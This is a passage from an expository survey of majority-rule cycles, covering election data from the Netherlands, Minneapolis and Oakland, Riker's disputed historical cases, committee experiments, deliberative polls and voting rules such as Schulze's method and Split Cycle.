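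Close results do not necessarily make a cycle likely. In the survey of the 2017 Dutch election, D66, a centre-left party, beat the conservative VVD by 342 respondents to 327, and the VVD beat the left-wing GroenLinks by 376 to 368. D66 also narrowly beat GroenLinks. There would have been a cycle if both of the VVD's results had gone the other way. But a few more left-wing respondents would have put GroenLinks ahead of the VVD while also increasing D66's lead over the VVD, and a few more right-wing respondents would have put the VVD ahead of both. Reversing both results would have required more respondents who ranked GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 third, and only about 50 of the 938 respondents had that ranking.

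Barbaro and Kurella think ideology explains why cycles are rare in general. People gave lower ratings to parties further from their own position on a left-right scale, so a party in the middle seldom came last. This is only a loose version of single-peakedness, because one dimension was not enough to account for the ratings in most elections. Barbaro and Kurella needed two dimensions in 34 per cent of elections and three in 49 per cent.

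Other studies of national elections have found a few probable cycles. Barbaro and Kurella cite cycles in Denmark in 1994 and the United States in 2016. They also cite work by Desai and Kalandrakis, who found in 2025 that most of 196 parliamentary elections had no strict Condorcet winner. Every one of those elections had an undefeated party, however, so the lack of a strict winner is not evidence of a cycle among the top parties.

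### Minneapolis and Oakland

Both American elections without a Condorcet winner used instant-runoff voting. This method eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-choice votes, transfers each of that candidate's ballots to the voter's next choice, and repeats until one candidate has a majority of the remaining votes.

In November 2021, five candidates stood for the Ward 2 seat on the Minneapolis city council. After two weak candidates were eliminated, 8,915 ballots ranked at least one of the remaining three: Yusra Arab, Cam Gordon and Robin Worlobah. McCune and McCune (2021), in *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election*, found that, head to head, Arab beat Gordon, Gordon beat Worlobah and Worlobah beat Arab. Gordon was eliminated because he had the fewest first places, and Worlobah won the final round by 19 votes, but she had fewer first and second places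 combined than either rival. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) calls the cycle atypical of ranked-choice elections and says that in such a case each candidate is likely to be the weakest by some measure.

The second cycle occurred a year later in an Oakland school board election with three official candidates and 26,432 ballots. McCune (2023), in *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election*, describes how a wrong software setting at first produced the wrong winner. The software ignored 235 ballots whose first line was blank or had a write-in name. This eliminated Mike Hutchinson instead of Pecolia Manigo, and Nick Resnick won the final round. The correct count gave the seat to Hutchinson, but he would have lost to Manigo in a head-to-head contest.

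| Contest | Votes | Winner's share of voters with a preference | Winner's share of all voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arab against Gordon | 4,324–4,098 | 51.3% | 48.5% |
| Gordon against Worlobah | 3,708–3,635 | 50.5% | 41.6% |
| Worlobah against Arab | 4,056–4,037 | 50.1% | 45.5% |
| Resnick against Manigo | 12,352–11,753 | 51.2% | 46.7% |
| Hutchinson against Resnick | 12,421–12,165 | 50.5% | 47.0% |
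| Manigo against Hutchinson | 11,370–11,322 | 50.1% | 43.0% |

A cycle disappears once the threshold exceeds its narrowest majority, which is 50.12 per cent in Minneapolis and 50.11 per cent in Oakland, counting only voters with a preference between the two candidates. A threshold of 50.2 per cent would remove both cycles, but the majority preference would still be intransitive. In Minneapolis, Arab would still beat Gordon and Gordon would beat Worlobah, but neither Arab nor Worlobah would beat the other. Above about 50.5 per cent, only Arab's win over Gordon would remain, and above 51.4 per cent none of the three pairs would have a winner. Oakland's cycle would break up in the same way at almost the same thresholds.

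None of the six contests would have a winner if a candidate needed the support of more than half of all voters, because so many people ranked only one candidate. Either way, both cycles are far from the two-thirds limit for three options. They show that cycles happen under simple majority rule, but neither is a supermajority cycle.

If ten voters who preferred Worlobah to Arab had preferred Arab instead, the Minneapolis cycle would have ended and Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. In Oakland, Hutchinson would have been the Condorcet winner if 25 voters had moved him above Manigo. Todd and Volić find the same cycles, but their tallies differ from these by up to 43 votes and give margins of 15 in Minneapolis and 46 in Oakland for the narrowest contests, instead of 19 and 48.

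The blanks on the ballots matter more than these small discrepancies. In Minneapolis, 1,572 people ranked Arab but neither Gordon nor Worlobah. If 823 of them preferred Worlobah to Gordon and the rest preferred Gordon, Worlobah was the Condorcet winner. Another 822 ranked only Gordon, and if 421 of them preferred Arab to Worlobah and the rest did not, Arab was the Condorcet winner. Minneapolis voters could rank only three candidates, and some of these voters may have used their places on candidates who were eliminated early. McCune considers Oakland the cleaner case because its voters could rank everybody. Even there, 3,740 people ranked only Resnick, and if just 1,895 of them preferred Hutchinson to Manigo and the rest preferred Manigo, there was no cycle. These voters may have been indifferent between the candidates they left unranked, but that can't be determined from the ballots.

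### Few candidates, many policies

The elections in these collections have five to seven candidates on average, and the list is fixed before anyone votes. Their records can therefore reveal cycles only among those candidates and contain no information about policies that nobody put forward.

Suppose a third of a city's voters share the preferences of each of the three councillors in the schools and roads example, and the city chooses between three candidates. One candidate offers 11 million for each service, another 14 million and the third 8 million. Every voter prefers the first candidate, so the records show a unanimous Condorcet winner. But the councillors' series of votes started from the winner's budget and ended with one that everyone likes less. The five budgets in that series form a cycle, and the election records contain no evidence of it.

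Longer lists also contain many more sets of three options that could form a cycle. Five candidates form 10 such sets, while 100 drafts of a law form 161,700. If each set were as likely to be cyclic as in Barbaro and Kurella's surveys, we would expect about 100 cyclic sets among the drafts. Those cycles might all be among unpopular drafts, leaving a clear winner. The true rate could be higher or lower, since drafts need not fall on a left-right scale as parties roughly do.

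Direct evidence would be hard to collect because a hundred drafts make 4,950 pairs, and few people would compare them all or carefully rank the whole list. Researchers would have to use a model to fill in most of the preferences, and in Minneapolis and Oakland much smaller gaps in the data were enough to leave the cycle in doubt.

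## Case histories and experiments with committees

### The order of the votes

When majorities cycle, whoever decides the order of the votes can decide the result. In the earlier group of 100 voters, 40 rank the options x, y, z; 30 rank them z, x, y; and 30 rank them y, z, x. If the group votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, with a simple majority deciding each vote, there are three possible orders.

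| First vote | Second vote | Winner | Winner if voters look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| x beats y, 70–30 | z beats x, 60–40 | z | y |
| y beats z, 70–30 | x beats y, 70–30 | x | z |
| z beats x, 60–40 | y beats z, 70–30 | y | x |

In a cycle of three options, if people vote for the option they prefer at each vote, the option that enters last always wins. A chair who wants x to win only has to keep it out of the first vote.

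If voters look ahead, the winners change, but the chair can still determine the outcome by choosing the order of votes. In the first row, voters know that z would beat x in the second vote but lose to y. Their first vote is therefore a choice between z and y as the final outcome, and 70 of them prefer y. That includes the 40 who like x best, so they have to vote against it. Each order has a different winner, so a chair who wants x and expects voters to look ahead would choose the third order.

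Requiring 67 votes doesn't remove this power either. Suppose z is the status quo and the chair allows one vote on each of the other options. If y comes up first, the group moves to y and then to x, as in the earlier example of a broken chain. If x comes up first, it fails against z, and the group ends up with y.

Legislatures normally vote on amendments before they vote on the bill, which can let opponents defeat a bill by amending it. Let y be a bill, x the same bill with an amendment, and z the existing law. Suppose 70 of 100 legislators prefer y to z. The amendment passes by 70 to 30, but the amended bill then loses to the existing law by 60 to 40. Political scientists call x a *killer amendment* if somebody proposes it in order to defeat the bill.

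The 30 legislators who rank the existing law first can pass the amendment only with the votes of the 40 who like the amended bill best. If those 40 looked ahead, they would vote against the amendment and get the unamended bill, their second choice, instead of the existing law, their last. So a killer amendment works only if enough of the bill's supporters fail to foresee the result or can't risk letting their constituents see them oppose the amendment.

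William Riker believed that manoeuvres of this kind had shaped American history. He called the art *heresthetic*, which Saunders (2005) explains as winning by changing the agenda or the issues at stake. Riker's examples included the Wilmot Proviso, Lincoln's election and the Seventeenth Amendment, which let voters elect senators directly.

### The Wilmot Proviso

In August 1846, during the war with Mexico, President Polk asked Congress for an emergency appropriation that would in effect begin acquiring northern Mexico. Northern Democrats in the House of Representatives proposed an amendment, the Wilmot Proviso, to ban slavery in any land the United States acquired. The House added the ban and passed the amended bill, but the session ended before the Senate voted on it. In 1847 the House passed the ban again, the Senate refused it, and the House then accepted an appropriation without it.

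Riker claimed that the House at first ended up with the outcome it wanted least, neither an appropriation nor a ban. He also claimed that its members' preferences formed a cycle among three options: no appropriation, an appropriation without the ban, and an appropriation with it.

A majority voted to add the ban, so the cycle could only have run in one direction. The House would have had to prefer the appropriation with the ban to the one without it, the appropriation without the ban to nothing, and nothing to the appropriation with the ban. Three groups could produce this result if none of them had a majority alone:

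- Southern members who wanted the land but would rather have had nothing than accept the ban.
- Northern Democrats who wanted the land free of slavery but would have taken it anyway.
- Northern Whigs who opposed the war and wanted no land, but disliked the acquisition less if it came with the ban.

These positions are plausible, but the House passed the amended bill, which is evidence against the last step of the cycle. Taken at face value, the votes show that a majority preferred the appropriation with the ban to no appropriation, so the amended bill beat both of its rivals and was the Condorcet winner. There was a cycle only if some members voted for the amended bill although they would have preferred no appropriation.

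Some Whigs may have done so, perhaps to put a vote against slavery on record or because they expected the Senate to stop the bill. But this is a claim about their motives, which the roll call alone cannot establish.

The political scientist Gerry Mackie has argued that Riker got this history wrong. Mackie's *Is Democracy Impossible?* criticises Riker's accounts of politics before the Civil War. In his book *Democracy Defended* (2003), Mackie examines Riker's alleged cycles case by case and argues that they depend on false assumptions about what people wanted.

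Riker's own theory makes the historical claims harder to defend. Mackie says Riker's school holds that nobody can infer voters' real preferences from the results of a vote. If that is right, results are also poor evidence for a cycle. Riker could reply that speeches and individual roll calls contain more information than totals, which is true, but the case for a cycle then depends on how well the speeches are interpreted.

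### Other disputed cases

In 1956 the House debated federal aid for building schools. Representative Adam Clayton Powell of New York moved to deny the money to segregated schools. The House adopted his amendment and then defeated the amended bill. Riker presented this as another cycle and argued that the original bill would have passed if the amendment hadn't driven away its southern supporters.

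These votes fit a cycle better than those on the Wilmot Proviso. The amended bill beat the original, and the existing law beat the amended bill. Members never voted between the original bill and the existing law, because the procedure drops the original once an amendment passes. With only two votes on three options, the roll calls can be evidence against a cycle but can never show a complete one.

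Mackie discusses the Powell amendment under the heading "Assuming irrational actors". Riker's account requires many supporters of school aid to have voted for an amendment that would defeat it. They might have misjudged the final vote, or cared more about opposing segregation than about getting the money. In the second case, they may have preferred no bill to the unamended one, which could remove the cycle.

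Riker also claimed that the presidential election of 1860 involved a cycle among Abraham Lincoln, Stephen Douglas and John Bell. Nobody recorded second choices, so he estimated them. According to *1860 and electoral systems* (2008), a blog post about the dispute, he assumed that 75 per cent of Lincoln's voters preferred Bell to Douglas. The post agrees with Mackie that this is implausible, since Bell got only about 2 per cent of the vote in the states that Lincoln carried. Without the assumption, Douglas beats Lincoln and both beat Bell, so there is no cycle.

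Lincoln's voters affect the contest between Douglas and Bell only through their second choices, so Riker's cycle depends on his estimate of those choices. Bell's 2 per cent counts first choices and does not directly measure how Lincoln's voters ranked the other two. Still, it makes a preference for Bell on the scale Riker needed seem unlikely, and the burden of proof is on Riker because he claimed to have found a cycle.

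In *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making*, Riker argued that the order in which a body considers its options helps to determine the outcome, and he found a cycle in the votes at the Constitutional Convention of 1787 on how to choose the president. Mackie replies that Riker treated similar proposals as if they were the same one. If a group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to a revised version of A, those preferences don't form a cycle. When Mackie separates the proposals, the cycle Riker found disappears.

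A few researchers have looked for legislative cycles without relying on Riker's cases. In 1996 Browne and Hamm reported evidence of one in the French National Assembly, during the first stage of its work on the 1951 electoral reform. That year Thomas Stratmann looked for cycles in federal grants to American congressional districts from 1985 to 1990. He reasoned that if majorities cycled, each district would win in some years and lose in others, so the districts' totals over the period would be more equal than their grants in a single year. He found that the totals varied more, and concluded that the same districts tended to win.

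However, this comparison is weak evidence against unstable majorities. If each year's winners were drawn independently at random, the variance of the six-year totals would be about six times that of a single year. More variation in the totals therefore rules out a regular rotation of winners but not constantly shifting coalitions.

Ingham (2013) describes the main reply to Riker as one that disputes his factual premises, and Mackie's work has become the most detailed version of that reply. *Can Populism Be Defended?* finds it less convincing as an answer to Riker's theory, which is a separate question. If all of Riker's examples fail, we lose his evidence that cycles were common in American politics, but we don't gain evidence that they were rare, because he chose his cases and most legislative votes leave the same gaps in the evidence.

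### Committees in the laboratory

Experimenters can avoid guessing at people's preferences by using payments to set them. Fiorina and Plott (1978), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, asked committees of five to choose a point on a plane. Each member had a different favourite point and earned more money the closer the committee's choice came to it. Members could not tell each other how much they stood to earn.

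The committee began at an unattractive point near the edge of the plane. A member could propose another point, which replaced the current one if a majority voted for it. This continued until a majority voted to adjourn, and the current point then determined everyone's earnings.

In one series of experiments by Fiorina and Plott, one member's favourite point was undefeated under simple majority rule, and the committees' choices clustered closely around it. In another series, the researchers moved that member's favourite slightly, so that every point lost to some other point. By McKelvey's theorem, a suitable sequence of majority votes could then lead to almost any point. Yet the committees still chose points near the middle, with only slightly more scatter than before.

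The details of the procedure affected these results. Some earlier experimenters had stopped a committee as soon as one proposal had beaten five rivals. Fiorina and Plott calculated that this rule would have changed the outcome for 17 of the 40 committees in their first series, if the members had behaved the same way. Committees playing for large sums of money also behaved considerably differently from those playing for small sums.

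Other researchers found the same sensitivity to payoffs. In four series of experiments with five-person committees, every set of preferences had a Condorcet winner that was the favourite of exactly one member. The committees chose it more than 90 per cent of the time when the payoffs gave members strong preferences, but less than 51 per cent of the time when the preferences were weak. McKelvey and Ordeshook, in *Some Experimental Ambiguities with Respect to the Core*, noted hints that an undefeated option predicts choices less well when the committee chooses from a short list rather than a plane of options.

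Committees stay near the middle even when every point there can be beaten. One explanation is that voters who look ahead avoid covered points. A point is covered if it loses to some other point and to everything that beats that other point. *Aspiration Models of Committee Decision Making* (Grofman and Godfrey 2014) reports that William Bianco and colleagues reanalysed nearly a dozen of the classic experiments in 2006 and found that about 90 per cent of the outcomes were uncovered.

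A simpler theory, that committees settle on points that lose to few others, also accounts for about 90 per cent of the outcomes. Both theories predict outcomes in roughly the same central region, so the experiments provide little evidence for one over the other. Grofman and Godfrey add that neither theory explains how a committee that makes its own proposals reaches that region.

### Repeated decisions

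Most of these experiments ended after one decision, which is a serious limitation because a committee could settle near the middle once and still choose something different the next day. *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016) used two of Fiorina and Plott's sets of preferences but had each committee decide repeatedly. When there was an undefeated point, the committees moved away from it over time. Once again, removing the undefeated point had no noticeable effect.

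A larger experiment in Cologne extended this design, with 240 participants in 48 committees of five. The committees chose points on a plane measuring 200 by 150 units. In each of 20 rounds, a computer picked a random member, who could keep the previous choice or propose a replacement. Everyone could see what each option would pay every member. The researchers varied whether an undefeated point existed and how far apart the members' favourite points were, with 12 committees in each of the four conditions.

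| Members' favourite points | Undefeated point | Average move per round | Scatter of a committee's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close together | Yes | 6.0 | 11.7 |
| Close together | No | 9.4 | 13.9 |
| Far apart | Yes | 24.9 | 40.7 |
| Far apart | No | 27.5 | 44.3 |

Riker had argued that without an undefeated option, greater conflict would make decisions less stable, because the losers would try harder to overturn them. Conflict had a large effect in the Cologne experiment, but the effect was about as large when an undefeated point existed. The absence of such a point made little difference. Its clearest effect was on the average move among members with similar preferences, which just missed statistical significance at the 5 per cent level. With 12 committees in each condition, the experiment could have failed to detect a modest effect.

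The small difference can also be read in two ways, because committees without an undefeated point were steadier than Riker expected and committees with one were less steady than the theory predicts. Of the fifteen committees that reached the undefeated point at least once, only three then stayed there. The committees tended to drift towards the member whom that point served worst, and members were more likely to accept a proposal if it improved the lowest payoff. In a quarter of all rounds, the proposer suggested a point that was worse for themselves than the current one.

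Concern for fairness can therefore hold a committee near the middle, but it also makes an undefeated option less attractive. The low stakes in Cologne may have encouraged generosity. A member could earn at most one euro per round, so giving up 50 points out of 1,000 cost five cents. The experiment doesn't show how the same people would have voted on a large tax bill.

When the right to propose passed to a new member, that member's payoff still rose by an average of 51 to 160 points, depending on the condition. But proposers got much less than they could have if everybody had voted strictly for their own payoff.

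Control over when a meeting ends can also matter. In a later experiment with two of Fiorina and Plott's sets of preferences, committees reached outcomes more favourable to the chair when only the chair could adjourn the meeting. Some of these meetings lasted more than three times as many rounds as those with a majority vote to adjourn or a fixed time limit. Meetings under the latter two rules did not differ much from each other.

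### Raising the threshold

Experiments on supermajority rules have mostly studied delay and bargaining. *Voting as a War of Attrition* (Kwiek, Marreiros and Vlassopoulos, 2017) examines committees that need a supermajority to choose between two options, where each delay leaves members worse off. Suppose 60 members mildly prefer A, 40 strongly prefer B, and a decision needs 67 votes. The 40 have more reason to hold out, so some of the 60 may give in. Waiting therefore lets members show how much they care, and in the model this can help the committee pick the better option more often than simple majority rule would.

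With a simple majority, people may instead agree too soon. Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2023), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, study groups dividing a sum that may grow if they wait. Under majority rule, members of a winning coalition may settle immediately because they could be left out of a later one. Under unanimity nobody can be left out, so waiting is safer. The laboratory results supported the prediction that majority rule can waste potential gains in this way, but the size of the effect differed from the prediction, partly because people shared more equally than the theory assumed.

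The effect on delay depends on the task. In *Voting Rules in Sequential Search by Committees* (2018), groups of three looked at options one after another and voted on when to stop. Under minority and majority rules, groups whose members had unrelated preferences searched longer than the theory predicted. In another experiment, committee members with private information told the truth more often and made better decisions under a unanimity rule. A likely reason is that each member's vote then always mattered.

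These designs cannot show whether a higher threshold prevents cycles. Two options cannot form a cycle at any threshold. Dividing money does create circular majorities, but the bargaining experiment measured when people agreed. A test for cycles would need to let later majorities overturn the agreement. Hoffer and Niederjohn also describe a heavy emphasis in the research on comparing simple majority with unanimity, which leaves out thresholds such as two thirds.

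A second legislative chamber acts somewhat like a higher threshold, since a proposal needs support from two majorities instead of one. Bottom, Eavey and colleagues explain in *The Institutional Effect on Majority Rule Instability* that this makes an undefeated option more likely. If six people vote as one body, any four can replace the status quo. If they form two chambers of three, four votes are enough only if two come from each chamber. Fewer coalitions can then change the policy, so more policies survive.

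### Discussion and single-peaked preferences

Discussion might also help committees avoid cycles, even if members still disagree about what to do. It could help them to see the options along the same line, for example from the cheapest and dirtiest source of electricity to the cleanest and most expensive. If everyone then prefers options closer to their own favourite, their preferences are single-peaked and majority preferences cannot cycle.

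*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested this with nine deliberative polls in the United States, Britain and Australia. In a deliberative poll, organisers interview a random sample of the public and invite its members to a weekend of discussion. Participants receive balanced briefing material, talk in small groups, question experts or policy makers, and then answer the original questions again.

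The polls covered 13 issues, each with three to five options and 132 to 343 participants. For each issue, List and colleagues found the line that fitted the rankings of the most participants and calculated the share it fitted. A share of 100 per cent means that preferences are fully single-peaked.

| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Share before | Share after | Change in percentage points |
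|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 48.6% | 62.7% | +14.1 |
| Moderate | 3 | 30.8% | 42.4% | +11.6 |
| High | 3 | 75.1% | 74.5% | −0.6 |

The average increase over all 13 issues was 10.1 points. The largest, from 51.5 to 80.3 per cent, was on whether towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share their property-tax revenue. The options on that issue had an obvious order, from full local control to compulsory sharing. Three of the issues, the British monarchy, the Australian head of state and New Haven's airport, had already received much attention, and List and colleagues suggest that people had in effect deliberated about them before they arrived.

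The starting shares are not directly comparable between issues with three options and issues with four. With strict rankings, some line always fits at least two thirds of people when there are three options, but the guaranteed minimum is only one third when there are four. All three prominent issues had three options, which left less room for improvement. List and colleagues adjusted for this, and the pattern remained.

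People who knew more at the end of the weekend moved further towards ranking the options along a common line. On the ten issues with enough factual questions to measure knowledge, the share of people whose rankings fit such a line rose by an average of 14.7 points among the better informed half and 5.2 points among the rest. On the prominent issues, the share rose by 8.1 points among the better informed and fell by 10.6 points among the rest. This suggests that learning plays a part, although knowledgeable people may differ from others in ways the polls didn't measure.

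The participants found a common way of arranging the options but continued to disagree about which to choose. On average, their first choices became slightly more divided, and agreement on the best option rose on only four of the 13 issues.

A before-and-after comparison cannot by itself show that the discussion caused the change, since participants also read the briefing material and talked to friends. The New Haven poll checked for this by having half of the participants discuss the airport first and the other half discuss revenue sharing first. On revenue sharing, each half moved towards a common line mostly while discussing that subject, so the discussion is the most likely cause.

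It is less clear whether deliberation removes actual cycles, because all 13 issues already had a Condorcet winner before the discussion. They all had one afterwards too, although the winner changed on eight of them. In a simulation with 101 voters and three options, List and colleagues found that a Condorcet winner became more likely as more voters had preferences that were single-peaked along the same ordering of the options.

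Majority preference can cycle even when nearly everyone's ranking fits a single line. Suppose 49 people rank three options x, y, z, another 49 rank them y, z, x, and two rank them z, x, y. The first 98 rankings are single-peaked on a line from x to y to z. But x beats y by 51 to 49, y beats z by 98 to 2, and z beats x by 51 to 49. The two people who don't fit the line are enough to complete the cycle. Requiring 52 votes to win would break it.

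## Rules that choose when majorities cycle

Raising the threshold can break a cycle, but it may leave several options undefeated, and a group often has to pick one. Voting theorists have proposed many rules for making this choice, and these differ mainly in how much of the information in the pairwise votes they use.

We can compare the rules on the hundred-voter example, where 40 voters rank x, y, z; 30 rank z, x, y; and 30 rank y, z, x. There, x beats y and y beats z by 70 votes to 30, while z beats x by 60 to 40.

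### What no rule can avoid

Some profiles are so symmetrical that no rule can treat all voters alike, treat all options alike and still pick a single winner. Suppose three voters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, and a rule picks A. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A turns the ballots into BCA, CAB and ABC, which are the same three ballots cast by different voters. A rule that treats voters alike must therefore still pick A, but one that treats options alike must pick B, the new name of the original winner. The same contradiction follows if the rule picks B or C.

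An impartial rule therefore has to declare a three-way tie or give each option an equal chance of winning. The argument doesn't depend on majorities, so it also applies to points systems. A rule that always picks one winner without using chance needs a tie-break, and Holliday and Pacuit (2020) point out in *Split Cycle* that such a tie-break favours some voter or some option.

The hundred-voter example is less symmetrical, so a rule can name a winner there. But if the rule also follows the majority when there are only two options, which May's theorem supports, the winner depends on whether a losing option is available. In any cycle of three, a majority prefers some other option to the winner, and that option would win if the third dropped out. If x wins in the example, z would beat it by 60 to 40 once y dropped out. Similarly, if y wins, x would beat it without z, and if z wins, y would beat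 it without x.

### The Smith set and the Condorcet set

The *Smith set* is the smallest group of options that each beat every option outside the group. If there is a Condorcet winner, the set contains only that option. In the hundred-voter example it contains x, y and z, so it doesn't help the voters choose among them. It uses only the winner of each pair, and on that basis the three options are in identical positions. Holliday and Pacuit quote the economist Nicolaus Tideman, who called a close variant of the Smith set "only half a voting rule".

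Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2014), in *The Condorcet set*, apply a similar idea to whole rankings. A ranking belongs to the *Condorcet set* unless another ranking agrees with the majority on all the same pairs and on at least one more. In the example, the set contains the rankings x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y, each of which disagrees with the majority on one pair.

These are exactly the rankings that a group can reach by deciding one pair at a time. If it votes on x against y and then on y against z, the results already place x above z, so it never votes on x against z. Starting with a different pair can produce either of the other two rankings. The Smith set consists of the options that come first in at least one ranking of the Condorcet set.

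Nehring and colleagues present this as a reply to Riker, who wrote that majority rule is "theoretically confused" when there is no Condorcet winner. They argue that majority rule still has a clear meaning but may allow several answers. They leave open how a group should choose among these answers, and the order of the votes can still determine which one is chosen.

### Minimax, or the lowest workable threshold

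*Minimax* selects the option whose worst defeat is the smallest. In x's worst defeat, 60 voters prefer the other option, compared with 70 each for y and z, so x wins. We can get the same result by raising the number of votes needed to defeat an option, one vote at a time. Every option is defeated at thresholds up to 60, but at 61 x is undefeated and y and z still lose. By Nakamura's theorem, a high enough threshold always leaves some option undefeated.

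Minimax can choose badly when several options are nearly the same. Suppose 54 of 99 residents prefer each of three park designs to a car park, and the other 45 prefer the car park to all three. In each group, a third rank the designs 1, 2, 3, a third 2, 3, 1 and a third 3, 1, 2. Each design then loses to another by 66 votes to 33, while the car park loses to every design by only 54 to 45. Minimax therefore selects the car park, although a majority prefers every park design to it. If the residents had considered only one design, the park would have won.

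The three designs are *clones* because every voter ranks them next to one another. Schulze (2018), in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, attributes this objection to Tideman and a related one to the mathematician Donald Saari. If all 99 residents reversed their rankings, the car park would beat every design and win again, so minimax would rate the same option both best and worst. Such cases seem to be uncommon. Schulze's own rule avoids both problems, and he cites random simulations in which minimax agreed with it almost 99 per cent of the time.

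### Dropping the weakest majority

In 1785, Condorcet advised rejecting the smallest majorities, one after another, until the rest are consistent. Goto, Nakada and Fujishige (2026) translate the passage in *A New Method for Finding the Schulze Winner Set*. In the hundred-voter example, this rule removes z's win over x, leaving x over y and y over z, so x wins.

With three options, there is strong support for choosing the one with the weakest defeat. Minimax and the three rules described below also do this, apart from ties. *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025) reports that Holliday and Pacuit have characterised Condorcet's three-candidate method by extending May's theorem. It also gives an axiomatic basis for a simple rule for elections with four or five finalists, but cautions that other theorems single out other rules and so highlight different strengths.

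With more options, following Condorcet's instruction can mean discarding the wrong majorities. In the park example, the smallest majorities are those against the car park, and they aren't part of any cycle. If the residents reject them first, they discard the one judgment on which the majorities were consistent. Three modern rules avoid this.

*Ranked pairs*, which Tideman proposed in 1987, takes the majorities from largest to smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. In the hundred-voter example, it accepts x over y and y over z, then skips z over x, which gives the ranking x, y, z.

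*Split Cycle* simultaneously discards the smallest win in every cycle. The winners are the options with no remaining losses. This again removes z's win over x, leaving x as the only winner. In the park example, the three designs' wins over one another are tied for smallest in their cycle, so all three are discarded. The designs' wins over the car park remain, so the three designs tie.

*Schulze's rule* compares chains of wins. The strength of a chain is the size of its smallest majority, and an option wins if its strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back. The chain from x to z through y has strength 70, while z's win over x has strength 60. The win of x over y has strength 70, while the chain from y back to x through z has strength 60. So x wins.

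Heitzig's *Social Choice Under Incomplete, Cyclic Preferences* uses objections and replies to justify choosing x even though 60 people prefer z. Those 60 voters object that z is better than x. Supporters of x can reply that if 60 votes are enough to exclude an option, then z is also excluded, because 70 voters prefer y to it, and so is y, because 70 prefer x. Applied consistently, the objection would exclude every option. Heitzig proves that some option can always answer every objection of this kind, including objections that are themselves chains, with majorities at least as large as those in the objection. *The River Method* (2025) calls the Split Cycle winners "immune" and notes that ranked pairs and Schulze's rule always choose from among them.

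Goto and colleagues found a procedure closer to Condorcet's that gives exactly the Schulze winners. It starts with the number of voters on each side of every pair, including the losing sides, and deletes the smallest numbers first. After each deletion, it removes any option that other options can reach by a chain but that has no chain back to them. In the park example, the procedure deletes the 33s and then the 45s, which are the votes for the car park against the designs. The car park now has no chain to any design, so the procedure removes it before deleting the 54-vote majorities against it.

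Schulze's rule is the most widely used of the three. By his count in October 2026, more than 200 organisations with over four million members in total used it, including the software project Debian.

### When a losing option joins

In the hundred-voter example, adding y to a contest between x and z changes the winner from z to x. Holliday and Pacuit don't think a voting rule should prevent this, because a majority prefers y to z, which is a good reason to reconsider z. Their objection is narrower and applies to *spoilers*. They call b a spoiler for a if a would win without b and a majority prefers a to b, but neither wins once b joins.

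Schulze's rule permits spoilers. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 20 votes, and D loses to all three by 2 votes. (McGarvey's construction can produce an electorate with these leads.) Schulze's rule declares a tie between A, B and C. Now add E, which beats C by 20 votes but loses to D by 20 and to A and B by 2. D beats E, E beats C, C beats A and A beats B, so D has a chain of 20-vote leads to every rival. Every chain back to D includes a 2-vote lead, so D now wins.

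Under Schulze's rule, D is now the only winner, although majorities prefer A, B and C to it. The rule reaches a single winner by letting E eliminate A and B, even though E loses to both. Under Split Cycle, E eliminates only C, which it beats, and A, B and D tie.

Holliday and Pacuit tried to measure how often the extra decisiveness causes this problem. They simulated elections with seven candidates and between 9 and 1,001 voters. In more than half of those in which Schulze's rule eliminated a Split Cycle winner, some candidate lost only because of a rival whom a majority ranked lower. For ranked pairs, in simulations with six or seven candidates, the figure was about 85 per cent when all rankings were equally likely. These percentages cover only elections in which the rules disagree, so they don't show how common the problem is overall.

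| Rule | Unaffected by clones | Excludes spoilers | More first places never make a winner lose | Ties become rare in large electorates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith set | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Minimax | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ranked pairs | Yes, with a suitable tie-break | No | No | Yes |
| Schulze | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Split Cycle | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The fourth column concerns new voters who rank a winning option first. Under ranked pairs or Schulze's rule, adding these voters can make that option lose, because their rankings of the other options also change the contests among those options. Holliday and Pacuit regard this as worse than giving voters a reason to vote strategically, which every reasonable method sometimes does. They favour Split Cycle. A group that must name one winner and dislikes drawing lots could reasonably give the last column more weight.

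### Using every threshold at once

Minimax uses only the lowest threshold that leaves an option undefeated. Okumura (2023), in *Consistent Linear Orders for Supermajority Rules*, uses every threshold. The motivation is Tovey's finding that high thresholds make cycles rare mostly by leaving pairs undecided. At each threshold, Okumura repairs the group's preference by taking its *transitive closure*, which places one option above another whenever a chain of wins leads from the first to the second. This places the options in a cycle above each other, so they count as tied. Okumura keeps only the rankings that agree with the repaired preference at every threshold.

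In the hundred-voter example, all three options tie at thresholds from 51 to 60. From 61 to 70, x beats y and y beats z, and the closure adds x over z. Above 70 there are no wins. The only ranking consistent with the results at every threshold is x, y, z. The closure restores transitivity, but it places x above z even though 60 voters prefer z to x.

One of Okumura's examples shows why no single threshold is enough. In it, 70 per cent of voters prefer a to b, 66 per cent prefer b to c, 64 per cent prefer c to a, and 60 per cent prefer each of a, b and c to d.

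| Share of votes that a win must exceed | What the repaired preference requires |
|---|---|
| 50% to just under 60% | d is last |
| 60% to just under 64% | Nothing |
| 64% to just under 66% | a above b, and b above c |
| 66% to just under 70% | a above b |
| 70% or more | Nothing |

A group that used only a 65 per cent threshold could rank d first, even though d loses every contest under simple majority rule. A group that used only a bare majority could not separate a, b and c. Combining the thresholds leaves only the ranking a, b, c, d. Okumura proves that this method yields exactly the rankings that Schulze's rule allows. A milder method, which turns the preferences in a cycle into ties without adding new comparisons, allows those rankings and every ranked-pairs ranking.

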